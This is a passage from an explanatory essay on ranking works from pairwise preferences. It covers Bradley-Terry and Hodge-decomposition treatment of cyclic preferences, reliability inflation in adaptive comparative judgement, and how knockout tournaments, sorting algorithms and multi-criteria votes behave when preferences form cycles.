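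Choosing pairs at random keeps the experimenter from steering the result. In *HodgeRank on Random Graphs for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, Xu, Huang and colleagues found two random designs promising for recovering quality scores from incomplete comparisons. But if only two of the three pairs of poems are compared, choosing them at random leaves the ranking to chance.

The ranking also depends on which works are included, even when readers compare every pair equally often. Suppose 55% of readers prefer poem D to poem E, so D ranks first when these are the only two poems. The experimenter then adds F, which is E with a misprint. Readers prefer D to F 55% of the time and E to F 95%. D's win rates add up to 1.10 and E's to 1.40, so E now ranks first, although a majority still prefers D to each of the others. These preferences contain no cycle and even satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity.

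Similarly, adding a near-copy of B would break the tie between A and C in A's favour, because A does better against B than C does. Adding a near-copy of A would put C ahead. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, adding a work would not change the order of the others.

### Separating the scores from the circle

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses the Hodge decomposition to split pairwise preferences into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The method can start from the margin for each pair, the share of readers who prefer one work minus the share who prefer the other.

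For the three poems, the margins are 0.6 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. If each margin were the difference between two poems' scores, the three would add up to zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. Instead they add up to 1.2, which Jiang and colleagues call the curl. Dividing the curl equally among the three pairs gives each a cyclic component of 0.4.

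| Preference | Margin | Part that scores reproduce | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum of squares | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

The cyclic component makes up 0.48/0.56, or 86%, of the squared total. The scores account for the other 14%, and A and C are again tied ahead of B.

With more works, the method uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the margins. If readers have compared every pair and all pairs have equal weight, each work's score is its average margin against the whole set, counting zero against itself. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that ranks candidates by how many others each voter places below them. The Hodge decomposition therefore ranks the works by wins too, but it also shows how much of the answers the ranking doesn't explain.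 Jiang and colleagues call this a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that a large cyclic component doesn't always mean that majorities form a circle. Suppose readers prefer one poem to a second 75% of the time, the second to a third 75%, and the first to the third 55%. These majorities rank the poems in a consistent order. But the margins round the loop are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1, so the cyclic component is 0.3 on each pair and makes up 53% of the squared total. The ranking gives the right direction for every pair but is a poor guide to the size of the majorities.

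Margins can also show a small cyclic component even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. If the same readers preferred the first poem to the third 90% of the time, as the model requires, the curl would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. The logarithm of the odds avoids this problem, but it is infinite whenever everyone prefers the same work. On this scale, the cyclic component of the three original poems is 83%.

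### Circles in judgments of video quality

*On Evaluating Perceptual Quality of Online User-Generated Videos* (Jang and Lee, 2018) applied the Hodge decomposition to 49 amateur videos from YouTube. Online workers watched two videos side by side and chose the one with better visual quality. They made 8,471 comparisons, about seven per pair. The cyclic component was 67% of the squared total, twice as large as the part the scores explained.

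Much of the cyclic component could be noise. The 49 videos form 1,176 pairs, but their scores contain only 48 independent differences, so the other 1,128 dimensions belong to the cyclic component. If the workers had tossed coins, about 96% of the squared total would have been cyclic. Even if scores explained their preferences perfectly, seven answers per pair would leave a lot of random error, and a typical majority of a little over 60% would be enough to produce a cyclic share of about 67%.

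Jang and Lee found that almost all the inconsistency was local, meaning it came from triads rather than longer loops. From this they concluded that people can easily tell apart videos of very different quality but struggle with videos of similar quality. The local share doesn't support that conclusion, since a cycle among the best, middle and worst videos is as local in the Hodge decomposition as a cycle among three neighbours in the ranking. When people have compared every pair, nearly all the inconsistency has to be local anyway, because any longer loop breaks down into triads. The conclusion may still be true, as preferences did become clearer when the difference in score grew.

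The distinction is more useful when many pairs are missing. Jiang and colleagues give the example of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A ranking of all six foods would then reliably place the second group above the first, but its order within each group would be unreliable.

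Researchers disagree about what to do with the cyclic component. Jiang and colleagues warn that cycles may be a real feature of the preferences, because a group can have a Condorcet cycle and one person can judge by several criteria. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, a 2017 paper on ratings of multimedia quality, uses the cyclic component to detect outlying answers, because not every online rater is trustworthy. This makes sense if careless raters cause the cycles, but if the cycles are real, removing the answers that don't fit will make the ranking look better than it is. For example, discarding the comparisons of C with A as errors would give a perfect fit and the ranking A, B, C.

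### Different scores from the same answers

When the Bradley-Terry model holds, different ways of estimating the scores agree, given enough data. When it doesn't, they can lead to different rankings. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, describe several kinds of score for ranking language models. Three of them, applied to the three poems, give three different results:

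| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average chance of winning (Borda score) | A and C tie, then B |
| Scores closest to the log odds | A just ahead of C, then B |
| Rank centrality | C, then A, then B |

The scores closest to the log odds give A a 51% chance against C. A had the same lead when reading order explained the circle, because both calculations divide the circle equally among the three pairs.

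Rank centrality models a reader who moves from poem to poem, choosing each next poem with a probability proportional to how often readers prefer it to the current one. From A, for instance, she goes to C seven times out of nine and to B the other two. In the long run she spends 36% of her time on C, 33% on A and 31% on B. C does well because it usually beats A, a strong opponent, whereas A gets most of its wins against B, which is weaker.

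Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, explain why comparing every pair equally often doesn't remove the problem. If readers report how much they prefer one work to another, the fitted scores under this design recover exactly the part of their preferences that scores can reproduce. If readers only pick a winner, maximum likelihood finds the closest Bradley-Terry model by a different measure of distance from the one the decomposition uses. For the three poems, maximum likelihood puts A ahead of B by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, while the decomposition puts A ahead by 0.51.

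All these methods rank B last, so the data are still useful. But whether A ranks above C depends on what we choose a score to mean. Frauen and colleagues note that no single ranking method is best by every standard.

### Models that keep the circle

One way to keep the circle is to add a cyclic term c to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds of A over B = u(A) − u(B) + c
log odds of B over C = u(B) − u(C) + c
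log odds of C over A = u(C) − u(A) + c

With c = 0.88, this matches the three poems exactly, but an order effect did too, so the fit isn't evidence for a cyclic term.

With more works, the circles become difficult to locate. Twenty works form 1,140 triads, but the cyclic component has only 171 independent parts, so different combinations of circles can produce the same component. Among four works P, Q, R and S, for example, a circle of Q, R and S is mathematically identical to a combination of three circles that all include P. To choose among these combinations, Singh and Davidov look for the smallest number of circles that explains the data. Preferring the simplest explanation is sensible, but they acknowledge that the assumption behind it generally can't be tested directly.

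Okahara and colleagues use a Bayesian model with three parts: scores, cyclic terms and the effects of known features of each pair. Its prior shrinks weak cyclic terms towards zero but leaves strong ones largely unchanged. The model can rank blocks of works, or report only the pairwise preferences that the evidence supports, rather than force every work into a single order. With enough data, the three poems would presumably share a block, and the list of preferences would show the circle. Okahara and colleagues applied the model to dominance contests between animals, so its value for aesthetic judgments is still unknown.

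In 2016, Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed the blade-chest model, which gives each competitor two lists of numbers. The "blade" describes where it is strong in attack, and the "chest" where it is vulnerable. In one version,

log odds of i over j = (blade of i · chest of j) − (blade of j · chest of i)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For the three poems, the lists might look like this:

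| Poem | Blade (sound, imagery, wit) | Chest (sound, imagery, wit) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 0.41, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0.85 | 0, 1, 0 |

A beats B because A is strong in sound, where B is weak. B beats C on imagery, and C beats A on wit. These numbers reproduce all three probabilities. In practice, the model estimates the lists from the results alone, so an entry may not correspond to sound, wit or anything else a reader would recognise. Okahara and colleagues similarly object that such models represent cycles only implicitly, which makes them hard to interpret and doesn't measure how large the cyclic component is.

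A mixture model divides readers into groups and gives each group its own Bradley-Terry scores. This suits a Condorcet cycle, but it can't reproduce the three poems' probabilities, which add up to more than 2, the limit for any mixture of consistent rankings. Fang and colleagues also describe mixture models as notoriously difficult to analyse.

### Letting the pair change what matters

Other models keep track of the works' features and let their influence depend on the pair. In one that Fang and colleagues describe,

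log odds of i over j = u(i) − u(j) + v · (x(i, in this pair) − x(j, in this pair))

Here x stands for a work's features as they appear in that pair, and v for the weight of each feature. One feature might be the work's position, which lets the model include an order effect. Frauen and colleagues also include a term for position, and they let the scores vary with the context of the comparison.

In 2020, Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano proposed a model in which people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that pair, for example those on which the items differ most. This can produce a circle. Suppose critics have given the three poems these marks:

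| Poem | Sound | Imagery | Wit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A reader who considers only the largest difference will compare A and B on sound, B and C on imagery, and C and A on wit. The better poem leads by four marks each time, and the preferences go in a circle. With weights of 0.35 for sound, 0.10 for imagery and 0.21 for wit, the model gives the familiar probabilities of about 80%, 60% and 70%. (Someone who followed May's rule and chose the poem that was better on more features would go round the circle in the opposite direction, because each loser leads by two marks on the other two features.)

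The cyclic term, the blade-chest model, the salient features and a strong order effect can therefore all fit the same three numbers exactly, and the experimenter needs different data to choose between them. If the cause is order, reversing the order of reading should reverse the cycle. If it is salience, the marks and weights should also predict preferences for a fourth poem left out of the fit, whereas a cyclic term estimated from A, B and C makes no prediction about a fourth poem.

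### When the plain model is the better choice

For 20 works, the Bradley-Terry model needs only 19 independent scores, whereas giving each pair its own probability would take 190 numbers. A blade-chest model that gives each work two lists of three numbers would use 120. Fang and colleagues say the Bradley-Terry model trades expressive power for parsimony.

Bradley-Terry scoring has fewer numbers to estimate, which makes each estimate more stable. Suppose readers compare 20 paintings of similar appeal, with 10 answers for each pair. The observed proportion for one pair has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry prediction for that pair also uses comparisons with all the other paintings, which reduces the standard error to about 5 points. The prediction will therefore be more accurate on average than the observed proportion, unless the cyclic component changes that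 pair's probability by more than about 15 points. With so few answers, a model that estimated every circle would mostly fit noise.

Bradley-Terry's advantage in accuracy over the observed proportion shrinks as the data grow. With 144 answers per pair, as in Kattner and Gast's experiment with paintings, a cyclic effect of about 4 points would make the observed proportion more accurate. Even so, the plain Bradley-Terry model fitted their pooled data well. Models that pull weak cyclic terms towards zero are meant to combine the strengths of both approaches. They stay close to Bradley-Terry when there are few answers and depart from it as evidence of a cycle builds up.

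The ranking by wins also has a clear meaning when the model is wrong. If readers compare every pair equally often, a work's average share of wins estimates the chance that a reader will prefer it to another work drawn at random from the same set. Fang and colleagues describe rankings by wins as quick to compute and robust. An organiser choosing paintings for a calendar may need nothing more. But someone choosing between two particular works should look at the direct comparisons between them, if there are enough.

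The plain model predicts individual pairs of the three poems poorly. Its predictions are off by 20 points on every pair no matter how many readers answer, whereas the raw proportions would be more accurate after a handful of answers per pair. A fair report would give the three proportions, which take up hardly more space than the scores.

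## Can a scale look reliable when there is nothing beneath it?

The reliability figure that examiners usually report can be high even when judges choose at random, if software uses early results to decide which works they compare next. New comparisons by separate judges would reveal this problem, but detecting a consistent bias or an effect of the other works in the set requires different tests.

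### How examiners turn comparisons into marks

In comparative judgment, examiners read students' work in pairs and choose the better piece, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, proposed the method in 2004 as an alternative to marking. A lenient marker gives everyone higher marks, but her leniency doesn't affect which of two essays she prefers.

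In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) tried the method on 564 school geography essays about river flooding. The 23 judges, all teachers or examiners, made about 150 comparisons each and typically took a little over two minutes per pair.

Examiners usually summarise the quality of the result as scale separation reliability (SSR). It estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the works:

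SSR = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

The geography essays' scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical standard error of 0.81, so the SSR was (4.96² − 0.81²)/4.96², or 0.97.

The judges compared only about 2% of the possible pairs. The software chose these by adaptive pairing, which matches works with similar current scores, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little. If one work has probability p of winning, the information from the comparison is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half.

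Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes how this worked for design portfolios in a project he helped to run. The software paired the portfolios at random in the first round. For the next three rounds it matched portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. It then estimated scores after every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 points apart, which means odds of roughly 2 to 1. Early projects of this kind reported very high reliability:

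| Works | Judges | Share of possible pairs compared | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 design portfolios (Kimbell) | 28 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 pieces of children's writing (Pollitt's 2012 report) | 54 | 1.6% | 0.96 |
| 564 geography essays (Whitehouse and Pollitt) | 23 | 2.2% | 0.97 |

The geography scores were suspiciously far apart. If they follow a normal curve, the better essay should win more than 99% of the time in half of all possible pairs. Yet when two examiners marked answers to a similar question, their marks correlated at only 0.59.

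The scores also correlated at only 0.63 with the marks the essays had received in the real examination. Unreliable marks explain part of the gap, because even perfectly reliable scores could not correlate with them above about 0.77. But if the scores and marks measured the same thing, the scores' true reliability would be about 0.67, not 0.97. Alternatively, the judges may have valued something different. Several mentioned the strength of an essay's argument, and the word "argument" doesn't appear in the mark scheme.

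### How random choices can produce a high SSR

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated the method and found that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate SSR. Even random data could produce values above 0.8. Suppose that all the essays are equally good and the judges toss coins:

1. In the first round, half the essays win by luck.
2. The software treats these wins as signs of quality and matches winners with winners and losers with losers.
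3. An essay that wins again appears to have beaten a strong opponent, so its score rises further than it would after a win over a random one.
4. Lucky and unlucky essays seldom meet, so few comparisons can show that they are equally good.
5. The scores spread out, but the standard errors hardly change, because the usual formula ignores the fact that earlier results determined the pairs.

In an extreme version of this effect, the software compares 100 essays in a first round, then compares the 50 winners only with each other and the 50 losers only with each other. The first round is the only link between the two groups, and the winners won every comparison in it. The best-fitting gap between the groups is therefore infinite, however many later comparisons the judges decide by coin toss. The effect is weaker in real schemes, because an early winner that keeps losing drops down the scale and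 is compared with some of the early losers.

If judges decided 16 randomly paired comparisons per essay by coin toss, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their standard error would also be about 0.5, so the SSR would be close to zero. If adaptive pairing increases the standard deviation to 1.2 without changing the standard error, the SSR rises to 0.83.

### The same problem with real essays

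*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) looked for the same inflation in real judgments. The works were 150 English essays by school pupils, according to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, which reuses the data. One set of examiners compared the essays using adaptive pairing, and another set used random pairing.

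The adaptive study had an SSR of 0.97. To check this figure, Vitello and Bramley had a subset of the essays compared in every possible pair, which gave a value of 0.82 (0.84 in the final analysis). The study with random pairing had an SSR of 0.70 (0.72 in the final analysis). Going by the all-pairs values, error made up five or six times as much of the variation as the adaptive figure implied. But 0.82 is still a respectable value, so the scale did reflect real differences between the essays.

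Although the adaptive study had a higher SSR, the scores from random pairing correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one.

Kimbell reports a similar problem with International Baccalaureate essays. Two teams judged the same essays separately. The SSR was 0.95, so the two teams' scores should have correlated at about 0.95, but the correlation was 0.64. Either the SSR was inflated or the teams valued different things. In two studies of mathematics, separate rankings agreed much better, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and an SSR of about 0.9.

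### The defence of adaptive pairing

Pollitt answered the criticism with his own simulations, basing the spread of true quality on earlier adaptive studies. Critics called this circular because they suspected the spread in those studies was inflated.

Camila Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch, from the software team behind the method, accepted in 2018 that the original procedure could inflate SSR, especially in early rounds and with inconsistent judges. Their solution, as Kimbell describes it, was to set a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 points between the works in each pair. They also advised users not to trust the SSR before round 15 with a 1.5-point gap, or before round 12 with a 2.5-point gap.

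A wider gap between two essays' scores helps because comparing them tests the scores more strictly. When the essays are 1.5 points apart, the higher-scoring one should win 82% of the time. If the judges are guessing, it will win only half the time, and the gap will shrink.

In conversations with Kimbell, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds would remove the bias, but he asked whether adaptive pairing would still be worth using. A comparison at that gap gives about 60% of the maximum information. With the spread of quality that Bramley considers realistic, random pairs would average about 50%, so adaptive pairing would have only a small advantage. The advantage would be larger if judges could separate the works much more sharply.

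Practice now varies. RM, which bought the original software, states in RM Compare's *Adaptivity* that 10 to 12 rounds are enough for most sessions, and gives an example with a reliability of 0.86 after 12. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended at least 12 rounds for the widest gap and more for the narrower one. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports that No More Marking, the largest provider, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of concerns about inflated reliability. No More Marking normally asks schools for 20 comparisons per piece of work.

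Hamilton and Tawn would rather correct the scores than give up adaptive pairing. In their simulations, the adjustment that No More Marking's software uses left substantial bias under Swiss pairing. A bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias from simulated repeats of the assessment, removed most of it. But the simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry model, so these results don't show that the correction would work for judges with intransitive preferences.

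*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 26 assessments in which researchers split the judges into halves. SSR accurately predicted how well the halves agreed, and a later analysis of 101 datasets supported this. These results don't contradict Bramley's, since his criticism concerns adaptive pairing rather than SSR in general.

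Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a replacement for SSR that compares the spread of the scores with the uncertainty in a Bayesian model. In their simulations, this measure rose as the rankings became more accurate. But like SSR, it is calculated from a single set of answers, so it can't show whether another panel would agree.

### Testing for circles

A lack-of-fit test can detect circles in the judges' preferences. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, base theirs on the part of the answers that the scores leave unexplained:

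R = Σ nᵢⱼ [average marginᵢⱼ − (scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ)]²

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times judges compared works i and j, and the margin is how much better they rated i than j. The test compares R with the values that noise alone would produce. Jiang and colleagues had already used R as their "certificate of reliability", but they had no rule for deciding when it was too large.

The older method, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940, counts circular triads. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping circles, the count detected the problem 8% of the time, while the new test detected it 82% of the time. Counting uses only the winner of each pair, whereas R also uses the margins and combines evidence from all the pairs.

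Singh and Davidov designed the test for margins rather than simple choices. They give a version for the Bradley-Terry model but describe it as not fully satisfactory. For the three poems, an ordinary chi-square test with 16 answers per pair would detect the misfit about four times in five.

The test needs triads in which judges have compared all three pairs. If the comparisons form a chain or any other pattern without a loop, R is always zero, as it would be for the three poems if judges had not compared one of the pairs. This seriously limits the test's use in education. If Whitehouse and Pollitt's software had chosen its pairs at random, only about 320 of the nearly 30 million triads of essays would have been complete. When judges compare each pair at most once, the test also requires a separate estimate of the noise or a list of the works suspected of forming circles.

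It also requires the original choices. A ranking calculated from scores, like each designer's in Zhu and colleagues' study, can't contain a circle.

A significant result doesn't show that the circles are permanent. Singh and Davidov found a significant misfit in all nine basketball seasons they tested, but the teams in the circles changed considerably from season to season. A team in a circle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams.

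A good fit doesn't show that the judges perceived any quality in the works. Coin tosses fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with every work at the same score. So do the choices of judges who always favour the longer essay, if the strength of that preference depends only on the difference in length.

### Testing the scale with new comparisons

Testing the model's predictions on new comparisons can expose random choices. After adaptive pairing, it isn't enough to hide some of the old comparisons and predict those. In the extreme example with 100 essays, suppose the researcher hides one first-round result. The winner still belongs to the group that met other winners, and the remaining first-round results still put that group on top, so the model will "predict" the hidden coin toss correctly.

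The researcher should instead hold the scores fixed and ask for fresh comparisons between works whose scores are far apart. For pairs 1.5 points apart, 30 new answers would almost always distinguish the predicted 82% win rate for the higher-scored work from the 50% expected from guessing. This test can also detect a strong circle, such as the one among the three poems, even if the model was fitted to only two of the three pairs. But it can't detect a bias that affects the old and new answers alike, such as one caused by a famous name on one of the works.

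Showing each pair in both orders reveals whether position decides the result. This matters for the geography essays because, from the fourth round, the second essay in each pair became the first in the judge's next pair, so she had usually just read the first essay. Reversing some pairs would show whether this gave either essay an advantage. It wouldn't reveal a preference for neat handwriting, which favours the same essay in both positions.

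Comparing the scores of separate panels directly tests SSR. If both panels choose at random, their scores should be unrelated, however high each panel's SSR is. The panels must work in separate sessions, each starting with its own random pairs. Splitting the judges after a single adaptive session would overstate the agreement, because the same early chance results influenced which works both halves compared.

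Even properly separated panels can agree for a bad reason, such as a shared liking for long essays. They can also disagree simply because their tastes differ. Repeating the comparisons with the same judges would help to distinguish differing tastes from guessing, since judges with stable tastes should agree with their own earlier answers.

The remaining test is to place the same works in a different set. The two International Baccalaureate teams judged the same essays, so their trial changed the judges but not the set. A researcher could put the same 20 essays into two batches that otherwise contain different essays, give each batch to a randomly chosen panel, and check whether the 20 come out in the same order. It wouldn't matter if all 20 scores rose or fell by the same amount, since only the differences between them count.

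Neither a good fit nor a high SSR within one set can replace this test. Suppose poems A, B and C have marks of 5, 1 and 3 for sound and 3, 5 and 1 for imagery. Readers will rank them A, C, B in a set where the other poems draw attention to sound, and B, A, C in a set where the others draw attention to imagery. The Bradley-Terry model could fit both sets perfectly, and separate panels could agree within each, even though the preference between A and B reverses. The test would miss influences that both sets share, including the wording of the question.

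## What do tournaments, sorting and part-by-part comparison return when preferences are cyclic?

When preferences are cyclic, a knockout tournament still produces a winner and a sorting method still produces a list, but the schedule or starting order determines which work comes first. That work is only guaranteed to belong to a group whose members each beat every work outside it. A lottery between the works avoids this arbitrary choice but doesn't identify a best work.

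### Why build a large verdict from small ones?

Few jurors could weigh up 64 poems at once, but most could say which of two they prefer. A recursive comparison scheme combines many such judgments into a verdict on many works or on long ones. Its main attraction is speed. Each match in a knockout eliminates one work, so 64 poems need 63 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 2,016.

In AI research, the problem is often that a person can't judge the whole thing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose having two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, a task that stays small even if the question is large.

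Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them by tournament. It compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and adjusts their Elo ratings after each match. Elo ratings come from chess and use the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model.

### In a knockout, the schedule can pick the winner

In a knockout tournament with three poems, one has to skip the first round. Suppose a large crowd decides each match by majority, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A skips the first round, B beats C and then loses to A. Whichever poem skips the first round wins in the same way.

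With smaller panels, the schedule affects the result slightly less, because the less popular poem sometimes wins a match. The last two columns use probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7.

| Poem that skips the first round | First match | Final | Its chance of winning with one reader per match | With 25 readers per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B | 60% | 85% |
| B | C beats A | B beats C | 48% | 83% |
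| C | A beats B | C beats A | 64% | 98% |

Having more readers makes each match more accurate but also makes the result depend more on the schedule. Drawing lots for the free place would be fair to the poems, but the winner would then depend almost entirely on the draw.

The organiser of a knockout can influence which work wins by choosing the schedule, which voting theorists call the agenda problem. *Voting Profiles Admitting All Candidates as Knockout Winners* (2024) studies electorates in which every candidate could win. A balanced knockout has 315 possible schedules for eight works and more than 600 million for 16. The work that beats the most others can always win under some schedule, as Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015) prove in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, but weaker works often can too.

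Kim and colleagues also consider competitors with a true order of strength, where the weaker competitor wins in a small share of pairs. With n competitors, an upset rate of about (ln n)/n, up to a constant factor, is enough to give every competitor a schedule it would win, with high probability. For 1,024 works, (ln n)/n is 0.7%. An organiser who sets the schedule could therefore choose any winner, even when taste is nearly consistent.

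This result concerns only what an organiser could do, and most random draws might still favour the strongest works. The organiser would also have to know all the outcomes in advance, which is possible only if the upsets are stable preferences. An organiser cannot plan a schedule around a reader's occasional mistakes.

### What a knockout does guarantee

The top cycle, also called the Smith set, is the smallest group of works whose members all beat everything outside the group. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) equivalently defines it as the set of works from which a chain of wins leads to every other work. If poem A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a chain of wins leads from each poem to the other two, so the top cycle contains all three.

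If there are no ties and the majority's choice wins every match, the winner of a knockout tournament always comes from the top cycle. Each member of the top cycle beats every work outside it, so it can lose only to another member, and the tournament can never eliminate them all. This holds for any schedule, even if some works skip rounds.

The guarantee is most useful when one work beats all the others, because that work is then the only member of the top cycle and wins every knockout. Gharat and colleagues found such a winner in all seven of their datasets of AI models. However, the guarantee rules out none of the three poems. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) also cites earlier research showing that the top cycle is usually very large.

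The top cycle can even contain a work that everybody thinks is worse than another. Suppose Condorcet's three critics also consider A*, a copy of poem A with a misprint:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | A | A* | B | C |
| Critic 2 | B | C | A | A* |
| Critic 3 | C | A | A* | B |

The critics read the poems one at a time and keep the winner so far. C beats A, B beats C, and A* beats B. The misprinted copy, A*, wins, although all three critics prefer the correct one, A. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) calls this the top cycle's main disadvantage, but a tolerable one, because empirical results suggest it rarely happens.

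### Sorting hides the circle

Merge sort is a standard way of putting a list in order. It divides the list in two, sorts each half, and then merges them by repeatedly comparing the works at the front of each half and moving the winner to the new list. Suppose it starts with the poems in the order A, B, C and treats A and B as one half:

1. A beats B, so the sorted half is A, B.
2. C beats A, so C goes to the top of the new list.
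3. Nothing remains to compare with A and B, so they follow in that order.

Merge sort returns C, A, B. Whichever poem starts third ends up first. Each poem in the list beats the next, so someone who checks only neighbouring poems will find nothing wrong. She would find the cycle only by comparing the last poem with the first and seeing that B beats C, a comparison merge sort never makes.

In longer lists, too, each work beats the next. If two neighbours in a merged list came from the same half, they were already neighbours there, so the higher one had beaten the lower one in an earlier merge. If they came from different halves, the lower one was at the front of its half when the higher one moved to the new list, so the higher one must have beaten it directly.

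*New Algorithmic Approaches for Computing Optimal Network Paths* (2009) points out that merge sort and quicksort both return a list in which each item beats the next, even when the results contain cycles. *Hamiltonian paths in tournaments* (Bang-Jensen, 2006) treats sorting as a special case of finding such an order for all the competitors. At least one such order always exists, but there are several when preferences are cyclic. The three poems have three possible orders. The five paintings that the art-show judge compared on composition and colour have 15, and each painting comes first in three of them.

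The sorting method can matter as much as the starting order. Insertion sort takes each new work, compares it with the lowest work in the list, and moves it up for as long as it wins. If the poems start as A, B, C, then A beats B and B beats C, so none of them moves. The reader has given no inconsistent answers and the starting order is the same, but A now comes first instead of C.

These lists still reliably place every member of the top cycle before all the other works, because a work outside the cycle can't beat a member and so can never stand directly above one. As in the gourmets' ranking of six foods, only the order within each group is in doubt.

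Merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons for 20 works, so at least 121 of the 190 pairs go untested. An experimenter could check for cycles by comparing a few extra pairs that are far apart in the sorted list, or by sorting the works again from a different starting order. If the second sort produces a different list but the reader's answers to individual pairs haven't changed, the reader's preferences must contain a cycle.

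### Comparing part by part

Judges often compare works on one criterion at a time, such as sound, imagery or wit. If they then follow May's rule and choose the work that wins on most criteria, their choices can form a cycle even when the ranking on every criterion is transitive.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles of this kind in HELM MMLU, which tests language models on questions from 57 academic subjects. These are the results for three models in formal logic:

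| Place | Accuracy | Time taken | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 seconds) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49 seconds) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so majority rule over the three criteria produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. One cycle in a subject is weak evidence that cycles are common, because 23 models form 1,771 sets of three, and they searched several combinations of criteria. If three criteria ranked the models independently and at random, about 98 of the 1,771 sets would form a cycle. In 1,426 of 3,486 other combinations of models and criteria, the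 rankings were single-peaked in every subject, which rules out cycles.

Adding up marks removes a cycle, but only with information that the votes don't contain. Take the critics' marks for sound, imagery and wit again, which were 5, 3 and 1 for poem A, 1, 5 and 3 for B, and 3, 1 and 5 for C. Under May's rule these marks lead to a circle, while the totals depend on how much each criterion counts:

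| Criterion that counts double | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 | Three-way tie |
| Sound | 14 | 10 | 12 | A, C, B |
| Imagery | 12 | 14 | 10 | B, A, C |
| Wit | 10 | 12 | 14 | C, B, A |

Someone has to decide how much a mark for wit is worth compared with a mark for sound, and that decision determines the winner. If a critic can only say that one poem is wittier than another, but not by how much, the difference between 3 and 5 has no meaning, and neither do the totals.

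Averaging each work's ranks on the different criteria needs no marks and can't produce a cycle. But, as with rankings by wins, adding a work can change the order of the others. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked language models this way on world history, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 other models. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude lost a place on time, GPT-3.5 didn't, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

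With several readers as well as several criteria, the result can also depend on which votes the organiser combines first. Suppose five readers compare poems P and Q:

| Reader | Sound | Imagery | Wit | Preferred on most criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | Q | Q |
| 2 | Q | P | Q | Q |
| 3 | Q | Q | P | Q |
| 4 | P | P | P | P |
| 5 | P | P | P | P |

A majority of readers prefers poem P to poem Q on every criterion. But if each reader votes for the poem they find better on most criteria, Q wins by three votes to two. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It can arise with only two poems, so it can affect a comparison that contains no cycle.

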